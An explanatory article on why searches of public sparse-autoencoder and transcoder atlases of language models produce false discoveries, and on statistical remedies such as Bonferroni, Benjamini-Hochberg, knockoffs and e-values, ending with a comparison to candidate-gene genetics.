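# False discoveries in research on shared maps of AI model internals

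## What the shared maps contain and how researchers search them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. The field currently focuses mainly on large language models, which are networks that read text in small pieces (tokens) and predict the next one. Anyone with a copy of such a model can record every number inside it. But the numbers are unlabeled, so the recording doesn't show which part concerns French grammar and which part concerns flattery.

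Since 2024 a few laboratories, and more recently some very small groups, have published large catalogues that give provisional names to features inside AI models. Such a catalogue, or atlas, may contain a dictionary of features, maps of how much each feature contributed to an output, stored recordings of the model's internal state, or all three. Researchers search an atlas for entries associated with a behaviour that interests them. With tens of millions of entries to search, they can find something that resembles almost any idea, and some of the matches they report will be false discoveries.

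### From activations to features

The maps are built from activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with about 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 62 layers. The main channel running through them, the residual stream, carries 5,376 numbers for each token. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes recording the residual stream after every layer, plus the model's initial coding of the text, which gives 63 lists of 5,376 numbers, or about 339,000 numbers per token.

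A single position in such a list often has no clear meaning. The working hypothesis behind most atlases is that models represent concepts as directions, that is, as particular combinations of those numbers, and that any one token involves only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer list f and sets every weak entry to zero, so that few entries remain. Its second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each entry in f. It adds these directions up, each weighted by its entry, to give an approximation x̂ of the original. Each entry with its direction is a feature (some papers say "latent"). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

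L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

This is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty of λ for each active feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct activations using only a few features at a time. The training objective doesn't measure whether those features match human concepts, so researchers have to establish that afterwards. The set of features also depends on the settings. For example, a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. McDougall and colleagues add that the field has no consensus on what makes a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

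### How features get their labels

To name a feature, software collects passages on which the feature fires strongly, and a language model writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open pipeline in which language models both write the labels and score them. In the scoring test that McDougall and colleagues used, a model receives the label and a shuffled set of passages and must pick the ones on which the feature fires.

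A feature's label can be based on little evidence. The public browser Neuronpedia computed activations for the features of Google's first atlas over 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, according to *ConceptViz* (2025). Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, had trained each of the atlas's dictionaries on at least 4 billion tokens, so a rare feature may have only a handful of examples in Neuronpedia's smaller sample to base a label on. People can sometimes write better labels than a model does. Neuronpedia once ran a game in which players labeled neurons, the model's built-in units, and half of the more than 10,000 entries scored higher than GPT-4's labels, according to Lin (2025) in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*.

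Labels of this kind also describe what activates a unit, which can differ from how the unit affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description does not mention John. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. They consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples of strong firing, and look for labels that predict firing on unseen passages and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

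### Attribution maps and stored activations

An SAE feature indicates that some information is present in an activation. Attribution maps estimate what the model then does with that information. Many of them use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to approximate the output of a layer's block of neurons from its input. If the researcher holds fixed the way the model moves information between tokens, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another becomes linear, and software can add up the contributions. This produces a graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes include the features that fired and the links are estimated contributions. Software then prunes the graph to the part that matters for predicting a particular token.

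These graphs describe the imitation, and sometimes its features nearly copy single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a check of 13 public transcoders for features whose incoming and outgoing directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, these near-copies made up at least 40% of the graph nodes for every transcoder but one. Someone who finds the same thing in a transcoder atlas and in a catalogue of neurons may therefore not have two independent pieces of evidence for it.

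Activation datasets store how strongly features fired on a fixed collection of texts, so users don't have to run the model themselves. In March 2025 Lin said Neuronpedia's downloadable data contained more than 60 million features and similar entries, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations, from 11 models. Because the texts are fixed, any oddity in them affects the results of everyone who uses the dataset.

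### The main releases

Later releases followed the example of Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. The main release held more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

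Its successor came out on 19 December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, and describes the release as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to the company's knowledge. It includes SAEs for three places in every layer, as well as transcoders.

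The main new release of 2026 is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in May with SAEs for every layer of seven models. Smaller releases have followed, such as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a self-trained set for a single model that includes precomputed scores for how specific each feature is to computer code.

| Release | Features | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|
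| Gemma Scope | over 30 million | total from Lieberum and colleagues, who add that many features likely overlap |
| Gemma Scope 2, 27B base model only | about 52 million | 62 layers × 3 places × two dictionary widths (16,384 and 262,144), at one sparsity setting; widths from McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope, all seven models | about 37 million | layers × width × sparsity settings in *Qwen-Scope* |
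| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | about 2.6 million | 64 layers × 40,960 features |

With a second sparsity setting and the chat version included, Gemma Scope 2 has roughly 207 million entries for that one model, not counting transcoders. Many of them must be near-duplicates, since the dictionaries describe the same activations several times over, but a search can still return any of them.

Most people meet these releases through Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin founded in 2023. By 2026 it offered more than five terabytes of material and a search over 50 million entries. A visitor can type a concept and get the features with the closest labels, or type a passage and get the features that fire on it most. The site also draws attribution graphs and lets visitors steer a model, which means adding to a feature's strength and watching how the output changes. (Ablation is the reverse operation: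 removing the feature's contribution.)

Atlases have also begun to move beyond SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented an atlas of the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November, with descriptions that AI agents wrote after running experiments. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe an activation directly in prose, without a dictionary. The *Neuron Persona Library* goes furthest towards instant results, because it lets anyone search the results of steering, an experiment that researchers used to run after a search. It contains Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons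 was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model identified itself as something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. A language model wrote the labels, and the site notes that no human has checked them.

### A typical search

Suppose a researcher wants to know what inside Qwen3.5-27B makes it agree with users who are wrong. The usual method, which *Qwen-Scope* describes, is to compare two sets of examples.

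1. The researcher picks the behaviour and a dictionary. There is plenty of choice: for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, the download page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2* offers four layers, four widths and three levels of sparsity, which makes 48 dictionaries for the residual stream alone. The data have no influence yet, provided the researcher never comes back to this step after a disappointing result.

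2. Next come the prompts: conversations in which the model gives in to a false claim, and others in which it holds firm. If the two sets do not separate well, the natural response is to rewrite them, and at that point the data have begun to shape the experiment. Wording can matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B where the improvement was 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another.

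3. Software gives every feature a discovery score, typically its average activation on the first set minus its average on the second, and sorts the list. A public directory, *qwen3.5-27b*, lists 81,920 features for each layer of this model. The researcher keeps perhaps the top twenty. This is the heaviest use of the data in the whole procedure, because everything afterwards concerns only the winners.

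4. The researcher reads the twenty labels. Several concern punctuation or polite formulas, a few make no sense, and one reads "excessive praise". That one goes forward, so the choice now depends on the scores and also on which label suits the idea the researcher started with.

5. Steering replaces the model's internal state h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength of the push. Too little does nothing and too much produces gibberish, so the researcher tries several values and keeps one that gives fluent flattery. The output has picked the setting. (The *Neuron Persona Library* automates this: its software starts with a strong push, backs off while the reply is incoherent, and keeps the strongest coherent one.)

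6. The write-up announces a "sycophancy feature". Nobody had a hypothesis about that particular feature before step 4. The discarded prompts, the other nineteen candidates and the failed strengths may get a sentence or nothing, and that selection too follows the results.

This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, and none of it is misconduct. It becomes a problem when researchers use the same prompts to pick a feature and as the evidence for it.

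### Why so many people search the same objects

Training a full set of dictionaries costs far more than most academic groups can afford. Lieberum and colleagues gave this as their reason for publishing theirs, and McDougall and colleagues still call comprehensive suites expensive compared with simpler tools. Once a set is public, other groups can use it without paying to train their own. Results also become easier to check, because a sceptic can look up a numbered feature in the public dictionary and rerun the experiment.

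Reusing dictionaries saves work, but it also concentrates research on the same ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues found many studies that edit models or build systems with a dictionary someone else had trained. If a dictionary contains a misleading feature, such as one that tracks prompt length but is labeled as honesty, every team that searches it for honesty can find that feature. Their agreement would look like replication but would come from one shared error. No one counts the searches that found nothing, so readers cannot tell whether a striking match came on the first attempt or the five-hundredth.

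### Chance, weak comparisons and overstated claims

Suppose a researcher chooses one feature in advance and finds that it fires more strongly on prompts where the model gives in. The null hypothesis is that the feature has no connection with the behaviour, and the difference came from the luck of which prompts fell into which set. To see how large a difference luck alone can produce, the researcher shuffles the "gives in" and "holds firm" tags at random 1,000 times and recomputes the difference each time. If about 30 of the shuffles match or beat the real difference, the p-value is about 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is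 true, and in that case a single test at this threshold produces one about one time in twenty.

Chance is one source of false discoveries, and testing more features produces more of them. If a researcher tested 81,920 features with no connection to the behaviour, thousands would pass a significance threshold of 0.05 unless the researcher corrected for the number of tests.

A weak comparison can produce a false discovery even when the result isn't due to chance. The conversations in which the model gives in may also be longer, or the users in them more insistent. A feature that responds to exclamation marks would then rank first with a tiny p-value, and would do so again on fresh prompts of the same kind. Fixing this requires a better contrast rather than more data, such as prompts that differ only in the behaviour, pushes of equal size along other directions, or the same analysis on a network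 with random weights.

An overstated claim goes further than the sound result behind it. In one of *Qwen-Scope*'s case studies, a model given an English prompt drifted into Chinese. The Qwen team ranked features by how strongly they fired on the faulty reply, found a Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the language mixing stopped. This is decent evidence that suppressing the feature changes this output. But the team also offers the feature as an explanation of the failure, which is a claim about how the model behaves without intervention. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit, but an account of the unedited computation needs further tests, including tests of other routes by which the model could have produced the same words.

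## Testing thousands of features in one study

A researcher might want to know which of the 32,768 features in a dictionary fire differently when a model gives in to a false claim. The researcher runs one test per feature and keeps every feature with p below 0.05. Even if no feature is related to the behaviour, each has a 5% chance of passing, so the researcher should expect about 1,638 false positives (32,768 × 0.05).

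If 100 of the features have a real connection and the study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting each of them, the tests find about 80 of the 100. The other 32,668 features produce about 1,633 false positives by chance. The researcher ends up with about 1,713 findings, all with p below 0.05, and about 95% of them are false.

The share of false discoveries depends heavily on how many real features there are. With 3,000 real features instead of 100, the same study would report about 2,400 true features and 1,488 false ones, making 38% of its discoveries false. Nobody knows the number of real features in advance, so a useful correction has to work for any number.

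### Bonferroni: limiting the chance of any false positive

The oldest remedy controls the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. For m independent tests of features with no connection to the behaviour, each at threshold α, that probability is

1 − (1 − α)^m

because (1 − α)^m is the chance that every test correctly comes out negative. At α = 0.05 the formula gives 51% for 14 tests. It gives 95% for 60 tests, the number that *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses to show how three false positives can be expected from luck alone. For 32,768 tests a false positive is a practical certainty.

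The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. It rests on a simple fact: the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of m tests has at most an α/m chance of a false positive, the chance of getting any is at most m × α/m = α. For 32,768 features the threshold becomes 0.05/32,768, or about 1.5 in a million. (Geneticists use a fixed threshold of the same kind when they search the whole genome.)

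This argument holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another. However, the correction can miss many real features. If the test statistics follow a normal curve, a feature with an 80% chance of passing at 0.05 has only about a 2% chance of passing at 1.5 in a million, so the researcher would find about 2 of the 100 real features. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure.

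### Benjamini-Hochberg: limiting the share of false positives

A researcher who plans to follow up fifty candidates may not mind if five turn out to be false. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected value of

false positives reported / all features reported

with the ratio counted as zero when the list is empty. Their procedure takes a target q, here 0.1, and works as follows.

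1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the kth p-value its own limit, k × q/m. With 32,768 features, the limit is about 0.000003 for the first, 0.00003 for the tenth and 0.0003 for the hundredth.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report the k features with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own limits along the way.

The limits come from estimating the share of false discoveries at each possible cut-off. If the researcher reports every feature with a p-value up to t, at most about m × t features should pass by chance. If k features pass in total, the estimated false share is m × t/k. Setting t to the kth p-value and requiring this estimate to be at most q gives the limit in step 2. The procedure therefore uses the highest cut-off at which the estimated false share is no more than q.

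The table applies all three rules to the example. It assumes independent, normally distributed test statistics and 100 real effects of equal size. The last two columns show the same study with four times as many prompts.

| Rule | True features found | False features found | True, with 4× prompts | False, with 4× prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 80 | 1,633 | 100 | 1,633 |
| Bonferroni, familywise rate 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 79 | 0.05 |
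| Benjamini-Hochberg, FDR 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 98 | 11 |

Adding prompts helps far more than switching to a different correction for multiple testing. With a correction in place, more prompts let a study recover most of the real features, but without one they don't change the number of false positives. Interpretability researchers can often generate prompts in an afternoon, whereas medical researchers would have to recruit patients to get the same benefit. The added prompts do have to differ substantially from one another, because a thousand variations on one template carry much less information than a thousand unrelated conversations.

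Each guarantee covers only the family of tests included in the calculation. If the researcher searches four layers of the model and reports the best, the family has 131,072 features and the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 4 in ten million. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, looked for the features behind eleven tasks and applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each task. That is reasonable, but it controls the false discovery rate for each task's list, and not necessarily for whichever list a reader picks out as the most interesting. The family also excludes tests that other teams run on the same dictionary.

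### Why features move together

The table assumes that features are independent, but SAE features are far from independent. The encoder for one widely used GPT-2 dictionary computes 24,576 features from only 768 numbers, so they can't all vary freely. Features are also correlated because topics and words occur together in text. Guo and colleagues point out that one concept can spread over several features with related scores. This happens through feature splitting and absorption, where a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one.

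Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) faced this problem in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They tested it on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue text such as "Anna and Tom left the office, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. They compared all 24,576 features between failures and successes, and 146 differed significantly after Holm's correction.

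The top feature was labeled "cryptographic keys" and fired almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 and on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the 45 prompts, 5 features passed instead of 146. Part of that drop must come from having only 19 failures left, but the single word "keys" probably accounts for much of the original list. They also generated four more sets of prompts. The model kept failing on the "keys" prompts in each set, but the top feature was replaced by others that had been close behind it in the first run.

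Holm's correction did its job here, because these differences were not due to chance. It just could not show that most of the 146 "findings" might be one finding. (Nor could it show what the top feature does: suppressing it failed to restore the model's accuracy.)

Correlation between features doesn't change the expected number of false positives at a fixed threshold, but it makes them tend to occur together, so one study may get a few hundred and the next several thousand. This affects the methods differently.

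The Bonferroni correction stays valid when features are correlated, but it loses power. If the 32,768 features were really 1,000 groups of exact copies, dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by 1,000 would be enough. Dividing it by 32,768 would lower the true familywise error rate to about 0.0015.

The proof for Benjamini-Hochberg requires the p-values of the null features to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Roughly, a small p-value for a null feature must not make the other p-values tend to be larger. Features that fire in each other's place may well break this condition. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but for m features it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 features.

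According to *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), the ordinary procedure usually keeps the average share of false discoveries below the target in practice, even when tests are correlated, but the share can vary widely between studies. The procedure may report nothing in most studies and, in the few where it reports something, return a list with a much higher share of errors than the target. The average over all studies can still be below the target, but that doesn't make a researcher's single list reliable.

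Candès and colleagues' second objection is that testing features one at a time shows only whether each is associated with the behaviour. A feature that does not influence the outcome but is correlated with one that does will pass such a test, and a larger sample makes it more certain to pass. To exclude these features, a researcher has to test whether each feature adds any information once all the others are known.

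### Knockoffs

The knockoff method, which Candès and colleagues extended from linear regression to outcomes of any kind, answers that question by giving each feature a fake twin. A feature counts as null if it says nothing more about the outcome once the values of the other features are known. The fake twins, or knockoffs, must satisfy two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged. The knockoffs therefore have the same correlations with one another, and with the other features, as the originals do.
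- The software generates the knockoffs from the features alone, without looking at the outcome, so they carry no extra information about it.

The researcher then fits one predictive model to the originals and knockoffs together and computes, for each feature,

W = importance of the original − importance of its knockoff

The importance can be the size of a regression coefficient, for example. A null feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. A large positive W is evidence of a real connection.

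This symmetry also gives an estimate of the errors. Null features with W above some value t should be about as common as null features with W below −t, and the researcher can count everything below −t. The selection rule, called knockoff+, takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with W ≥ t. The added 1 makes the guarantee exact. It also sets a minimum length for the list, because even with no negative values at all the ratio is 1 divided by the number selected. At q = 0.1 the rule selects at least 10 features or none, and at q = 0.05 at least 20 or none.

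Knockoffs remain valid when features are correlated, but they have less power. When the other features almost determine a feature, its knockoff must be almost identical to it, so its W stays near zero even if the feature matters.

The method requires the researcher to know the distribution of the features. This is easier with language models in one respect, because anyone can run more unlabeled text through a model and record its activations. But it is hard to write down a distribution that resembles SAE activations, and the first test of the method on them ran into this problem.

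### What knockoffs found in Pythia-70M

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset was tagged positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features at layer 3. Estimating how features vary together requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar measured each feature's importance with a logistic regression that uses a penalty to push weak coefficients to zero.

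At a target FDR of 0.1, the rule selected 129 of the 512 features, with a cut-off of W = 0.158. The rule implies that at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158, since (11 + 1)/129 is just under 0.1. If the assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 should be false on average. That is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggested wording for reports, that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false positives.

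This was a sensible method to try, and the target was clear. Several of the conclusions go further than the method allows, however.

Knockoffs limit the false positives among the selected features, but they don't show that the other "75% represent noise." An unselected feature may have an effect too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences, or it may track sentiment very well but carry the same information as another feature. Enkhbayar's figures suggest that the procedure missed some features. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive and 180 were at or below zero. If null features fall equally on both sides, at most about 360 features are null, which leaves at least roughly 150 that carry extra information, more than the 129 selected. None of this applies to the 32,256 features that were never tested.

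A negative W means that a feature's knockoff beat the original in that sample. About half of all null features should have a negative W by luck, and the selection rule depends on this, so a negative value does not by itself show that a feature is misleading. Enkhbayar lists the five features with the lowest W, down to −0.445, and describes such features as actively misleading for the task.

Enkhbayar formed the groups by W, so the selected features had to differ from the rest in W. The evidence that they stand out clearly is that their average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and that the standardized difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 1.79. Taking the top quarter of a bell curve of pure noise gives a ratio of about 2 and a d of about 2.7, so only the ratio exceeds what such noise would produce.

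The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences that Enkhbayar used to fit it. The regression had 1,024 inputs, including the knockoffs, and a model with that many inputs can fit many chance patterns. Ordinary least squares with 1,024 columns of random numbers would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 coin tosses in its own training data. Enkhbayar's penalty would lower that percentage, but only a test on new sentences could show how much of the 77.4% is real.

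The most serious problem is that the knockoffs fail the swapping condition, which the guarantee depends on. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same means and correlations as the features, but SAE features are built to be zero most of the time. One of the top ten selected features fired on only 5.2% of the inputs. A Gaussian copy of it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract but says in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality.

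Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that errors in the assumed distribution can raise the false discovery rate by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small added term, where ε measures how easily the originals can be told apart from their copies in the data. The factor is close to 1 when the mismatch is slight, but when the original is often exactly zero and the copy never is, ε is infinite and the bound gives no protection. Barber and colleagues also cite simulations in which knockoffs that matched only means and covariances failed to control the rate for heavy-tailed features. Because such bounds describe the worst case, the true rate in Enkhbayar's study could still be near 10%, but the study does not establish this.

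Knockoffs involve random draws, and Enkhbayar used a single seed, so repeating the analysis with other seeds would show how stable the set of 129 selected features is. Rerunning the whole analysis with shuffled sentiment tags would show how often the procedure selects features when none are truly related to the tags.

### E-values and the freedom to stop

The methods described so far assume a finished dataset, but researchers experimenting on a model usually watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing. With ordinary p-values, this is a serious error. Someone who recomputes the p-value after every prompt until it falls below 0.05 will eventually get that result, even if the feature does nothing.

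E-values solve this by treating a test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that removing a feature is no more likely to hurt the model's answer than to help it. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and, before each prompt, bets half of the current capital on "hurt". A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the capital isn't expected to grow. After eight correct guesses in a row, the capital is about 25.6, so either the researcher has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

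The capital is an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The chance of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 1 in 20. In a running series of fair bets, even the chance that the capital reaches 20 at any point is at most 1 in 20. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so the researcher can check the capital after every prompt and stop at any time, as long as each bet is placed before its result is known and the losing bets stay in the total. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, add that a later study can continue from an earlier one by multiplying the e-values, so even a modest result of 3 is worth keeping.

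Wang and Ramdas also adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα). It then reports the top k. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, the requirement is 1,780/k:

| Features reported | Lowest e-value allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 6 | about 297 |
| 20 | 89 |
| 89 | 20 |

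A study can report six features only if each has an e-value of at least 297. In the betting game above, reaching 297 takes fifteen correct guesses in a row, since fourteen give only 292.

The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate however the features depend on each other. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sketches the short proof. If the procedure tests K features at level α and reports R of them, each reported feature has an e-value of at least K/(Rα). Each false one adds 1/R to the false share, which is at most α/K times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the null features. There are at most K null features, and each has an e-value with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof needs no condition on dependence because expected values add up in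 the same way whether or not the features are correlated.

This safety reduces statistical power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often achieves a false discovery rate far below its target, so it misses real effects it could have reported. Wang and Ramdas themselves say that p-values are often more powerful when their assumptions hold.

### Six features from 89 candidates

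In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop poster at the machine learning conference ICML, Khera applied these tools to SAE features. The test checks whether the model's behaviour depends on a feature by comparing that behaviour with the feature in place and with it ablated. It turns the sequence of paired results into a running e-value. The e-BH procedure then selects from the candidate features.

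Khera first tried this on a synthetic task where the right answer was known. In ten runs at a target of 0.05, the procedure made no false discoveries, as one would expect from a method that tends to be too conservative. It was better at recovering features with larger causal effects.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the procedure selected six of 89 candidates. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but such interpretations are flexible enough that a random set of active features might also do fairly well. Counting how many of the other 83 fit would make the comparison much stronger.

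Gaussian knockoffs selected no features from the same data, while e-values selected six. The two methods test different hypotheses, so these counts don't show that e-values work better. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activation adds information about the outcome, and Khera's method tests whether removing the feature changes the outcome. The minimum list length may also matter. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule at the same target of 0.05, knockoffs could only have returned 20 or more features or none, so they could not have selected just these six. The Gaussian fit is also as doubtful here as it was for Pythia-70M.

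### Certified Interventional Fidelity

A test of this kind shows that an effect exists, but researchers usually also want to know how large it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026) provides intervals for the results of experiments on a model's internals. Before starting, the researcher declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how each result will be scored from 0 to 1. The intervals are for the average score over those inputs and interventions.

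In place of an ordinary confidence interval, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each experiment. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true average at once, so the researcher can stop at any point. The construction again uses bets. For every possible average m, the software keeps a separate capital that bets against m:

capital after n experiments = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) × ... × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

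Here B is the score in each experiment and λ is the stake, which depends only on earlier results. When the capital against some m reaches 20, the software rules that value out, and the remaining values form the interval. Asiaee compares this with Hoeffding's simpler construction, which depends only on the number of experiments, not on how much the scores vary.

One set of experiments used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits to test how well simplified versions of it match the original. Each trial copied some of the hidden values from one image's run into another's and compared the two networks' predictions. The best simplified version kept 256 of 512 hidden units. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Calling the simplification "faithful" therefore means little without the swap rate. At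 the 10% rate, certifying agreement of at least 90% took 64 runs with the betting method and 1,141 with Hoeffding's.

The other set again used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, with circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the heads' normal activations and measured how much of the normal behaviour came back. All the circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 runs for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head one, while Hoeffding's method could not certify it for any circuit within 2,000 runs. After 2,000 runs, the intervals still extended about half a percentage point either side of each estimate, which is too wide to rank the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads.

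The framework also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and then reweights the results so that the average still refers to the declared population. Certification took 131 runs this way instead of 64, but the approach was more useful for finding failures.

For a search through many components, Asiaee uses Bonferroni and names e-BH as the next step. Correcting for 32,768 features increases the number of runs needed per feature less than fourfold. With Hoeffding's formula for a fixed number of runs, estimating one average score to within 0.05 takes about 740 runs without the correction and about 2,800 with it. Running ablation tests on every feature in the dictionary would then take some 92 million runs of the model, which is more than most groups can do, so researchers have to choose a short list first. If they choose it with the same prompts that they then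 use for the ablations, they lose the statistical guarantee.

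## How genetics moved from candidate genes to a common threshold

Reading DNA used to be expensive, so human geneticists studying an illness such as depression would pick a gene or two with a plausible biological connection to it and test only those. Most of the associations they reported turned out to be false. Around 2005, geneticists began to search the whole genome instead, and they settled on a p-value threshold of 5 in 100 million, a million times stricter than 0.05. Most findings since then have held up.

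### Plausible genes and small samples

A genetic variant is a position in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. Its alleles are the different versions found at that position. A candidate-gene study checks whether an allele is more common in people with a disease (cases) than in people without it (controls).

Researchers had sensible reasons for choosing their candidate genes. The most common antidepressants act on serotonin, so the gene for the protein that transports serotonin was an obvious candidate for depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a literature search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 hits for genetic association and depression, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Kamran, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Major Depressive Disorder*, report more than 1,500 studies of more than 200 genes, with conflicting results. Meta-analyses,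 which pool the results of many studies, existed for 26 of the genes, and seven of these had a result below p = 0.05. That is more than the one or two expected by chance, but several genes had more than one meta-analysis and so more opportunities to produce such a result, and pooling cannot recover studies that nobody published.

Positive results were more likely to be published. Among 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for interactions between candidate genes and the environment, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

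The median sample in those 103 studies was 345 people, far too few to reliably detect even the strongest variant found in a later study of about 480,000 people. That variant had an odds ratio of 1.044, meaning that each copy of the allele raises the odds of depression by about 4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to have 80% power to detect that effect at p < 0.05. With 345 people the power is about 6%, and a variant with no effect would reach significance 5% of the time, so a significant result from such a study is almost no evidence that the variant affects depression.

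Supporters of a gene had two ways to explain a failed replication. Some proposed that the variant raised the risk of depression only in people who had lived through stressful events. The paper proposing this for the serotonin transporter gene had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Others moved on to a different variant in the same gene. Either explanation could have been right, but because both were available, almost no result could count against a favoured gene. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of whether exercise changes the effect of such genes, notes that gene–environment interaction studies often reported large effects from modest samples and flexible analyses.

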